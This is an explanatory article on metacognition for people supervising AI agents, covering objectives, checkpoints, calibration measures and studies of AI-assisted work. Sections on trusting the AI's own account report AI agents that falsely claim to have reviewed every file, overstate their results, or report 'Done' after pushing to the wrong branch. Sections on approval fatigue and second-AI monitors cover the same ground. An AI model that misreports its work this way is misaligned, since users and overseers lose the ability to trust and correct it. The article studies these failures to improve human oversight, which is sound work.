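# Monitoring and Reviewing Work Done with AI: Guiding Prompts, After-Action Reviews and Skill Records

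## Metacognition and the four steps of working with an AI

Metacognition means observing one's own thinking and adjusting it. A student uses it when they notice they haven't understood a paragraph and reread it. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1960s, mostly in people who learn or solve problems alone. Since 2023, some researchers have applied the idea to people who work with generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. These people have to monitor both their own thinking and the AI's output to decide what to do next. It can help them to check progress against a stated objective, anticipate likely errors, review finished work, and record how their skills change.

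An analyst might use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to produce a weekly briefing from twelve sources. Every figure must be traceable to a source, and the work must take under three hours. The agent opens the documents, extracts the figures and drafts the text in minutes. But nobody can tell from the draft alone whether its figures are right, and each check takes some of the three hours.

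### The two-level model

The psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. In *Metamemory*, an account of how people manage their own memory, Nelson and Narens (1990) set out a model that later researchers still use. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the basic work of reading, remembering and deciding, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring carries information about the state of the work up to the meta level, which updates its model. Control carries decisions to start, continue or end an activity down to the object level. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. Speaking doesn't reveal what is happening at the other end of the line, and control alone likewise gives the meta level no information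 about the work.

The loop needs a target. A student preparing for an exam has some idea of how well they must learn each item now to remember it on the day. The student studies an item, judges how well they have learned it, compares that judgement with the target, and either moves on or tries again, perhaps with another method. Similarly, the analyst can trace a figure to its source, compare the result with the requirement, and send the agent back if the trace fails.

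However, the judgement of progress that ends the loop may be wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure they could recall all of them, but then recalled only 49%. Nelson and Narens suspect that people sometimes mistake what is still fresh in short-term memory for what they have stored, and their early results suggested that judgements made after a short delay were more accurate. The students had only one study session per item, so the 49% is not a general measure of overconfidence, but it does show that people can sincerely believe they are done when they are not. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection like a telescope, as an instrument with distortions that one can measure.

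Their model describes a single mind, but an agent does part of the object-level work outside that mind. An analyst who misreads a table may get some warning from a feeling of confusion, but has no such feeling when the agent misreads one. The loop still applies, but the analyst has to seek out the information that a feeling would sometimes have provided.

### Awareness, planning, monitoring, evaluation

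In *How to strengthen your metacognitive skills to collaborate effectively with AI*, Sidra and Mason (2023) turned metacognition into four steps for people who use AI. Both work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

1. Awareness: recognising when one's strengths, weaknesses and biases affect how one instructs the AI and responds to its output. The analyst may know energy statistics well and trade statistics poorly, and may have a habit of trusting any draft that opens well.
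2. Planning: using that self-knowledge to divide the work. The agent extracts figures from all twelve sources, and the analyst sets aside time to compare the trade figures with the originals.
3. Monitoring: checking, during the work, both one's own progress and the AI's progress toward the objective. An hour in, the analyst traces five figures and looks at the clock.
4. Evaluation: reviewing afterwards what went well and what did not, so as to work differently next time.

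When the analyst judges whether a draft is right, this scheme counts it as monitoring because the work is still under way, though people would usually call it "evaluating". Control has no step of its own, although Sidra and Mason include it in their definition of metacognition. The omission matters in practice because an analyst who notices after two hours that the agent's citations are unreliable has monitored well, but gains nothing until they change the method or stop.

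The four steps are advice that Sidra and Mason drew from research on learning and performance, and they did not report testing the whole sequence on AI users. They also wrote guiding prompts, which are questions for workers to ask themselves as they go. CSIRO's *The importance of metacognitive thinking in an artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled workforce* gives their team's reasons for expecting metacognition to matter. People apply to AI the mental shortcuts they learned from dealing with other people, and those shortcuts predict a machine's behaviour badly. An AI also lacks the back-and-forth feedback of a colleague. The team also cited AI's weakness with novel and ill-defined problems, a premise that has dated quickly. The point about shortcuts has aged better because it depends only on an AI having a different mix of strengths from a person.

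### Why generative AI raises the demand

Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues make the fuller argument in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024). They liken the user to a manager delegating to a team, who must know what they want, break it into tasks others can carry out, judge what comes back, and decide whether to delegate at all. They base their case on psychology and early user studies, and list many of its links as open questions. They also separate metacognitive demand from mental effort in general. For example, typing an instruction instead of speaking it takes more effort, but hardly more self-knowledge.

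Planning gets harder because the worker has to put goals into words. Someone writing an email to a senior colleague picks the right tone without naming it, but may have to tell an AI who the reader is and what tone to use. The analyst now has to define "traceable", for example by deciding whether a link to the front page of a 200-page report counts.

Many people skip this work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 people write two professional briefs each with an AI. On the second brief, 119 of them, or 40%, pasted in large parts of the task wording as their instruction, despite a cash bonus for the best work. The researchers read this as cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. That may be a little harsh, since pasting a well-written assignment is sometimes sensible, but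 a pasted instruction contains only the goals that somebody else wrote down. Kewenig and colleagues also point out that the longer an agent works alone, the fewer chances the user has to step in, and the more depends on the opening instruction.

Monitoring gets harder because the output reads well. People tend to take ease of processing as a sign of truth. In one experiment that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, participants judged answers more correct because they appeared sooner after the question. Generative AI quickly produces long, smooth text whether or not the content is accurate. Length also makes monitoring harder, because people settle for answers they are less sure of as a problem takes more effort, and the fortieth figure in a briefing looks as tidy as the first. Tankelevitch and colleagues were extrapolating from older research in 2024, because no studies had yet measured and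 manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI.

A bad result is also hard to interpret. The instruction may have been vague, the system may be poor at that kind of task, or the run may have been unlucky, since the same instruction can produce different output each time. The analyst would write a clearer instruction in the first case, do the work manually in the second, and try again in the third. The same ambiguity makes later evaluation less reliable, because a lesson drawn from one failed run may reflect only chance.

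The next step, choosing what to delegate, draws on awareness. It requires a fair estimate of how well one would do the task with and without the AI. Research on simpler aids, such as external reminders, found that people with less confidence in themselves offload more, even after controlling for their actual performance. An analyst who underrates their own reading may hand over the sources they would have handled best.

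### Reading effect sizes and odds ratios

Experiments on these practices usually compare the average scores of two groups, but the gap between averages is hard to interpret without knowing how much individual scores vary. Suppose analysts who plan in writing average 74 out of 100, and those who don't average 70. That four-point gap is large if nearly everyone scores within a point or two of their group's average, but small if scores range from 40 to 100. An effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. With a standard deviation of 8, the four-point gap gives *d* = 0.5. *g* includes a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

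In a study by Kewenig and colleagues, about half of the participants were randomly assigned a scaffold for the first brief, a temporary support built into the tool that led them through stating goals and breaking up the task. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief, but those who had used it still wrote better instructions, averaging 14.43 points out of 39 against 11.07. Scores varied a great deal, with standard deviations of about 11 to 12, so *d* was 0.29. This means that a randomly chosen person from the scaffold group would outscore one from the other group about 59% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% if the groups did equally well.

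Researchers often report an odds ratio for outcomes that either happen or do not. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. If 8 of 10 briefings pass a source check, the odds are 8 to 2, or 4. If 6 of 10 pass, they are 6 to 4, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 80% pass rate is a third higher than the 60% rate, so an odds ratio of 2.7 does not mean "2.7 times as likely" to pass.

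Three days after the writing session, 64.6% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 45.6% of the others. That is 1.4 times the rate, or an odds ratio of about 2.2. The published odds ratio is higher, at 5.07, because the researchers' statistical model also accounts for participants' backgrounds and individual differences in how likely they are to remember. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.21 to 21.25. Only about half the participants answered the follow-up. The result is decent evidence that the scaffold helped memory, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

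### Three kinds of performance

Assisted performance is the quality and speed of work done with the AI. Collaboration skill is what the worker contributes to it by choosing tasks, instructing, checking and correcting. Unaided skill is what the worker can do without the AI. A rise in assisted performance does not by itself show a rise in skill. If the analyst's employer installs a better agent, next week's briefing may improve although the analyst has learned nothing. In the scaffold experiment, the quality of the first brief was assisted performance, and the instructions people later wrote without the scaffold come closer to collaboration skill. Remembering a topic is different from all three, since unaided skill here would be the ability to write the brief alone.

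This distinction draws on an older one from Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's *Partners in Cognition*, which separated effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. Collaboration skill should be treated separately because people differ in it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) had 667 people answer multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.64 among participants who had answered more questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could estimate more precisely, so the overlap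 may be larger than 0.34 suggests. The questions were short and the two AI models are now old, so supervising an agent for three hours could well draw on a different mix of abilities.

A way of working with AI can improve people's performance while they have the AI and worsen it when they work alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Among 97 participants in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), those who did better with an AI tended to do worse afterwards on their own, with a correlation of −0.307. That correlation does not prove harm, since weaker participants may have relied on the AI more. The analyst faces the same trade-off,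 because letting the agent read all twelve sources may keep the briefing under three hours every week but gradually erode the familiarity with those sources that helps the analyst spot a wrong figure.

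## Tracking progress toward an explicit objective

To weigh that trade-off, the analyst must know where the briefing stands while there is still time to change it. In practice, monitoring and control means stating the objective, observing the current state of the work, measuring the gap between the two, and acting on it. For example, a dieter who wants to lose two pounds a week steps on the scale, compares the reading with the plan, and decides whether to have a second helping.

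A dieter can track progress easily because the objective is a number and a scale shows it in seconds. An objective like "a reliable briefing by this afternoon" is too vague to compare a draft against. When an AI does much of the work, most of the effort in tracking progress goes into stating the objective precisely and then getting a reliable measurement.

### Criteria, checkpoints and a stopping rule

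Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, a framework for deciding which work to give an AI, begin with what the task covers, what objectives it must meet and what a successful output looks like. They report no test of the framework, but the last of these questions is a good place to start. For the analyst, the answer might be:

- Every figure carries the page or table where it appears in the source, and matches it in value, unit and period.
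- The agent has read all twelve sources, and the briefing names any that had nothing new.
- A reader who knows neither energy nor trade can find the week's main change in the first paragraph.
- The work takes under three hours, including the checks.

Suppose the briefing has 40 figures and each takes two minutes to trace, so tracing them all takes 80 minutes. If the agent needs ten minutes to collect the figures in a table, and drafting and reading take another 30, a run with no problems lasts two hours. The first checkpoint should come after the table is finished and before drafting starts, because a wrong figure is easier to fix before sentences depend on it. At this checkpoint, the analyst traces ten figures picked at random, which takes 20 minutes.

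If four of the 40 figures are wrong, a random sample of ten will miss all four about 30% of the time. A sample of 20 will miss them about 5% of the time. Finding no errors in ten figures is therefore a reason to continue, but it doesn't show that the other 30 are right, so the analyst still has to trace them before sending the briefing.

The stopping rule might be to continue if no more than one of the ten fails, and otherwise to stop, change the instruction and run again. Because a full run takes two hours, the deadline prevents the analyst from starting a new one after the first hour. From then on, the analyst can cut figures, take over the worst sources personally, or ask for more time. It helps to write this down beforehand, because people are reluctant to drop a failing run after putting an hour into it.

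### Evidence from people pursuing their own goals

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) pooled 138 experiments with 19,951 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned adults either to a programme that prompted them to monitor their progress, for example with a pedometer or a diary, or to a comparison group that monitored less, differently or not at all. The programmes made people monitor far more often (*d* = 1.98). The researchers suggest this is partly because people left to themselves avoid finding out how they are doing, a tendency the paper calls "the ostrich problem".

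Goal attainment improved much less (*d* = 0.40). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the monitoring group would do better than one from the comparison group about 61% of the time. Even that may be an overestimate, because studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. When the team applied a standard correction that estimates the missing studies, the effect fell to 0.19, or about 55%. They argue that this correction can overshoot when studies differ as much as these did, but they also found that better-run studies tended to show smaller effects, so a range of 0.2 to 0.4 seems reasonable.

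Programmes had larger average effects when people recorded or reported their progress. The average effect was 0.43 in programmes where people physically recorded their progress and 0.29 in the rest. It was 0.47 where people reported their progress to someone, 0.55 where they monitored it in public, and 0.19 where they kept it private. These figures compare different experiments, so programmes that required a diary may have differed in other ways too.

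The effect also depended on what people monitored. Tracking a behaviour, such as snacking, changed that behaviour (0.79) but had no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Tracking outcomes improved them (0.62) but had no reliable effect on behaviour (0.17), though that last figure comes from only four studies. If the same holds for the analyst, counting documents opened will mostly increase the number opened, so it is probably better to count correctly traced figures.

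Most of the goals in these studies concerned health, and the participants monitored their own behavior, often with an instrument they could trust. The analyst, by contrast, monitors a system whose work is mostly out of sight, and every reading uses up some of the three hours. Monitoring can also backfire. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who monitored their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter spent longer in the sun and burned more than people without one. Perhaps they took a reassuring reading as permission to stay out, and an analyst might relax in the same way when an agent reports good news. The effect sizes shouldn't be applied to AI work, but the argument that people can't correct a gap they haven't noticed probably does apply, and writing the reading down takes almost no effort.

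### The worker's progress and the AI's

An agent may finish a draft while the analyst using it has checked nothing and understood little of it. The analyst therefore needs to track both how much of the agent's work has passed a check and how much of their own share is done. A note at the first checkpoint could read: "Agent: 40 figures extracted, 10 traced, 1 wrong (last year's value). Me: 2 h 30 left, trade sources unread. Correct it and continue."

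The second half of that note is easy to fill in. The first half depends on which signal the analyst uses.

| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate output, such as the table of figures | Whether the work is on course before there is a draft | Whether later steps will go as well |
| Automated test, such as a script that looks up every number in the draft in the checked table | Whether one exact condition holds throughout | Everything outside that condition, such as a correct number in the wrong sentence |
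| Source check | Whether a particular figure is right | The figures that nobody has traced |
| Activity log | Whether the agent opened a file or ran a command | Whether it understood or used the contents |
| The agent's stated confidence | Little, until someone has compared it with results on similar tasks | Whether the answer is right |
| The agent's report of completion | What it presents as finished, and so what to check | Whether the work is finished |

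The signals near the bottom of the table are the easiest to read, and people who delegate long tasks often see little else.

### How far to trust the AI's own account

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with their activity logs. The researchers gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or auditing the security of a billing service. Each required the agent to review a set of files and say how it had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log. Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although every model had room for all the material.

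Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% the agent said it had covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely reported a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users would have known to look further.

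Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour, so 67.9% is not a rate for everyday work. The study also shows the limits of logs, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

Agents seem to report somewhat more faithfully on ordinary work, but the results are still not reassuring. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real conversations between software developers and agents that write and run code against records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. The comparable figure for the demanding jobs, counting all runs, is about 55%, although the two teams defined a bad report differently.

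Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing tests, while outright invention was less common. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code was discarding every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. Resolving a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). Those times exclude the user's reading and thinking.

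An AI's stated confidence is separate from its report that a task is complete. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten small open models to estimate their chances of answering factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The estimates had almost no correlation with the models' actual accuracy (0.04). Special training raised the correlation to 0.73. But on topics far from the training material, the trained estimates mostly tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer, whether or not it was right. A model that reliably picks the same wrong answer would therefore look confident. This is also a reason to give little weight to an AI giving the same answer three times.

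These were small models, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so the 0.04 may not apply to the strongest current systems. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research, in which some studies report behaviour that resembles self-monitoring and others conclude that the models' confidence judgements are still poor. An analyst who wants to use an agent's confidence can ask for it for each figure and compare it with the tracing results for a few weeks before relying on it.

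### What users of coding agents do

If reports are unreliable, a user can instead approve each step. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. Part of the difference must come from routine commands that deserved approval, as the company concedes.

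Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated check that replaces these requests. Still, the decline fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve.

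Experienced users seem to move away from step-by-step approval. Blockchain News reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was above 40% by 750 sessions. But interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes these experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

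That looks like a sensible shift from many shallow checks to fewer, better-aimed ones, but it doesn't prove that the shift works. People who stay for 750 sessions aren't typical, someone who has stopped approving steps can only stop the AI by interrupting it, and The Decoder notes that experienced users may also be setting more ambitious tasks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. It covers about 400,000 sessions. A typical user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI rated each user's expertise in the task. Sessions by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

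The expertise rating depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so the link between expertise and success doesn't show that experts succeed because they monitor better. An AI also judged success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look expert.

### When output outruns review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company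 reached its target in the tenth month.

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's official measure of progress, the number of merged pull requests, didn't reflect any of these changes.

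He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the company's chosen count and found little evidence of it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. The researchers make clear, though, that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplished. The company may well have moved closer to its objective, but the count could not show whether it had.

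The same thing can happen to the analyst in an afternoon. The agent offers a richer draft with 90 figures instead of the planned 40, and tracing them all takes the whole three hours. After the first ten checks, 80 figures remain untraced instead of 30. If the analyst measures progress by the number of figures still untraced, they can see immediately that the extra output has set the work back, even though it looks like a gain.

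The remedy is to limit the work to what someone can check. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a software project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests from people not yet marked as trusted. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. The analyst can tell the agent to include no more than 40 figures.

### When the objective changes, or the AI misreads it

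Objectives sometimes should change. Suppose the analyst learns, an hour into the work, that a statistics office has revised last quarter's trade data. The revision is now the week's main news, and a briefing that meets the old criteria would be useless. The loop cannot detect this, because it measures progress toward the objective without checking whether the objective is still right.

People also change the target midway to excuse failure. One test is whether the analyst would have made the same change if the run had been going well. The revised data would have mattered either way, but deciding at two and a half hours that "most figures traceable" will do probably fails that test. The decision may still be right, since a failed attempt can show that the original objective was unrealistic, but then the briefing's readers need to know that the standard has dropped.

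When a change to the criterion is legitimate, the analyst records the new criterion, the time and the reason. The analyst then checks finished work against the new criterion, since work that passed earlier may now fail, and gives the agent a new instruction that withdraws the old one. The record matters because the criterion could otherwise change without anyone deciding to change it. If users make about 70% of planning decisions in coding sessions, agents make the other 30%, and some of those concern what counts as done.

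Misreading is harder to catch because the agent's report can be truthful. An agent might take "traceable" to mean that every figure has a working link. It adds and tests 40 links, then reports that 40 of 40 figures are traceable, but each link leads to the front page of a long report. The log matches the work, and the test passes because the agent wrote it from the same misreading.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case. A user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent combined the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong branch (a separate line of the code), so the pull request hadn't changed. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

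In both cases, it would have helped to use the result as its recipient would, by opening the pull request or clicking the link and looking for the number. More of the same evidence, such as 500 passing tests, would have been just as irrelevant. Checking this way takes less work if it's done early. The analyst can ask the agent to complete one figure from start to finish, then inspect it before the agent does the other 39.

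### Handing the monitoring to a second AI

If people tire and agents misreport, another AI could monitor the work, and there is decent evidence for this approach. In the experiment with the dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and it did no worse late in a session. Anthropic sells the product and the testers had little at stake, but low stakes don't easily explain so wide a gap. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise as automated review took over, although that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

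How a second AI checks a work report makes a large difference to what it catches. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into separate claims and checks each against the agent's records, guided by the kinds of misreporting they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. An analyst who only asks a second AI "is this right?" will probably get results closer to those from the one-line request.

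Even at the better rate, where a monitor catches 87% of wrong figures, it would catch all the errors only about 57% of the time if four of the 40 figures were wrong and its misses were independent. That's still useful, and human tracing isn't perfect either, but it falls short of "every figure".

A monitor that reads only the agent's report has no independent evidence to check it against. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that confident closing language can sway AI judges. The monitor needs the log, the sources and the original request. Adding agents isn't enough by itself. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review to helper agents, more of the reviews covered every file. But when a review still fell short, its report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because the helpers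 were sharing the work, not auditing it.

A second AI works from the same objective. If the written criterion is ambiguous, both systems may misread it in the same way and agree, and neither will detect that the reader now needs a briefing about revised trade data. Ronacher argues that machine-written code should go through the most critical machine review available before a person sees it. But if machines can't be held accountable, he says, people still have to be able to understand the output. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

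It probably makes sense for the analyst to let a second AI compare all 40 figures with their sources, and to spend the time saved on what the AI can't settle, including whether the criteria still fit the reader's needs and whether a random sample of the figures it passed is correct. The analyst will discover false alarms when looking into each flagged figure, but missed errors will be found only if someone checks the figures that weren't flagged.

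## How well people judge their own AI-assisted work

Neither an agent's stated confidence nor the analyst's own means much until someone has compared it with results. The analyst relies on judgements that a figure looks right, that a draft is mostly sound or that the agent has saved an hour. Researchers have tested judgements like these and found that people make some of them much better than others.

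### Measuring confidence against results

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes the ideal: when a perfectly calibrated person reports 70% confidence across a set of answers, about 70% of them are correct. The simplest measure is average bias:

average bias = average confidence − share of answers that are right

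Suppose a worker accepts ten figures from an AI's draft with 90% confidence in each, and seven are right. The worker's bias is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points, and a positive bias means overconfidence.

Average bias can miss serious errors because opposite mistakes cancel out. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, avoids this by squaring each error. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

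Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Each right answer at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The worker above scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so this worker's confidence carried no useful information. The worker would have scored 0.21 by stating 70% each time.

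That is only a little better, because a worker who is 70% confident in every figure can't tell which three are wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A second worker also gets seven out of ten right, but is 90% confident in six figures, all of them right, and 40% confident in the other four, of which one is right. This worker can find all three errors by rechecking those four figures.

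| Stated confidence | Right answers | Average bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 7 | +20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on six (all right), 40% on four (one right) | 7 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% on five (two right), 40% on five (all right) | 7 | 0 | 0.48 |

The last row describes someone who is more confident when wrong than when right. Their average bias is zero, but their Brier score is the worst of the four. *Position* (2026), a paper on metacognition in AI systems, warns that researchers will confuse different sources of error unless they separate bias from discrimination.

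A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second worker scores about 0.93, and anyone who states the same confidence every time scores 0.5. People tend to fall in between. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an average of 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for people who had worked with it, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that feedback that reduced offloading to the AI improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

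Ten answers are too few to judge anyone by. A worker who is right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right out of ten, but is very unlikely to get 35 or fewer right out of 50. The Brier score also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who is right 95% of the time and always says 95% scores about 0.05 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the analyst should compare scores only across similar briefings.

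### Reasoning problems solved with ChatGPT

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a study by Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues, tested whether people know how well they have done with an AI's help. As Koch summarises it, 246 people in the first experiment and 452 in the second solved logical reasoning problems of the kind used in the American Law School Admission Test. In the first experiment, people with the AI scored about three points above the norm for the test, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points.

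*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one instruction per question. Often they copied in the question and accepted the answer. Participants overestimated their performance even when promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Welsch suggests that a longer exchange might give people more cues about whether an answer is right. This is plausible, but a longer exchange with a fluent system could also make them more certain of a wrong answer.

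Without AI, the weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. The pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI. Koch attributes this to people judging themselves by the output in front of them. If the AI gives a weak and a strong reasoner equally polished answers, both have similar reason to feel good about them.

People who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident, which surprised the researchers. But they rated their own literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge may also overrate their test score. The finding is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI makes anyone's judgement worse. It is better evidence that workers who feel knowledgeable about AI should still do the checks.

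The four points don't measure how the AI affected people's self-knowledge, because people tend to overrate themselves without AI too. The problems were also self-contained puzzles, whereas an analyst who has followed energy statistics for years has other reasons to doubt a figure. In Koch's account, such independent knowledge should keep confidence closer to the truth.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) examined a related judgement, whether people think they could prove that an answer is right. The small study surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the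 hardest problem, the share of participants who believed their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. The share who thought they could prove their answer was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it was right.

Those figures are exploratory. The researchers recruited whoever was available, partly different people each time, and had no control group and ran no statistical tests. In a group of 23, 47.8% is 11 people, so if two people had answered differently, the figure could have moved by almost nine points. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their belief in the solution, so the gap may partly come from comparing different people. Still, the study suggests a useful question for the analyst, "Could I show someone where this figure comes from?" The answer can be no even when the analyst is confident in the figure, and the briefing's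 objective depends on being able to show the source.

### Time saved and time lost in METR's 2025 trial

It is harder to judge how much time AI saved than whether its answer is right, because people can examine the answer but have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well developers judge their own AI-assisted work. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with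 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it may have been slight, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers estimated. Their estimates had hardly changed after about 15 tasks each, averaging two hours. Outside experts who had never met the developers made the same mistake, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%, so vanity doesn't seem to explain it.

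Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did it by hand. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the time feel shorter, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

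The measured times contradicted the developers' impressions, but they also came from the developers, who reported the hours for each task after finishing it. These records were better than the impressions because each covered a single task and because the study chose at random which tasks got AI. That's encouraging for an analyst who has no research team and can only write down start and finish times.

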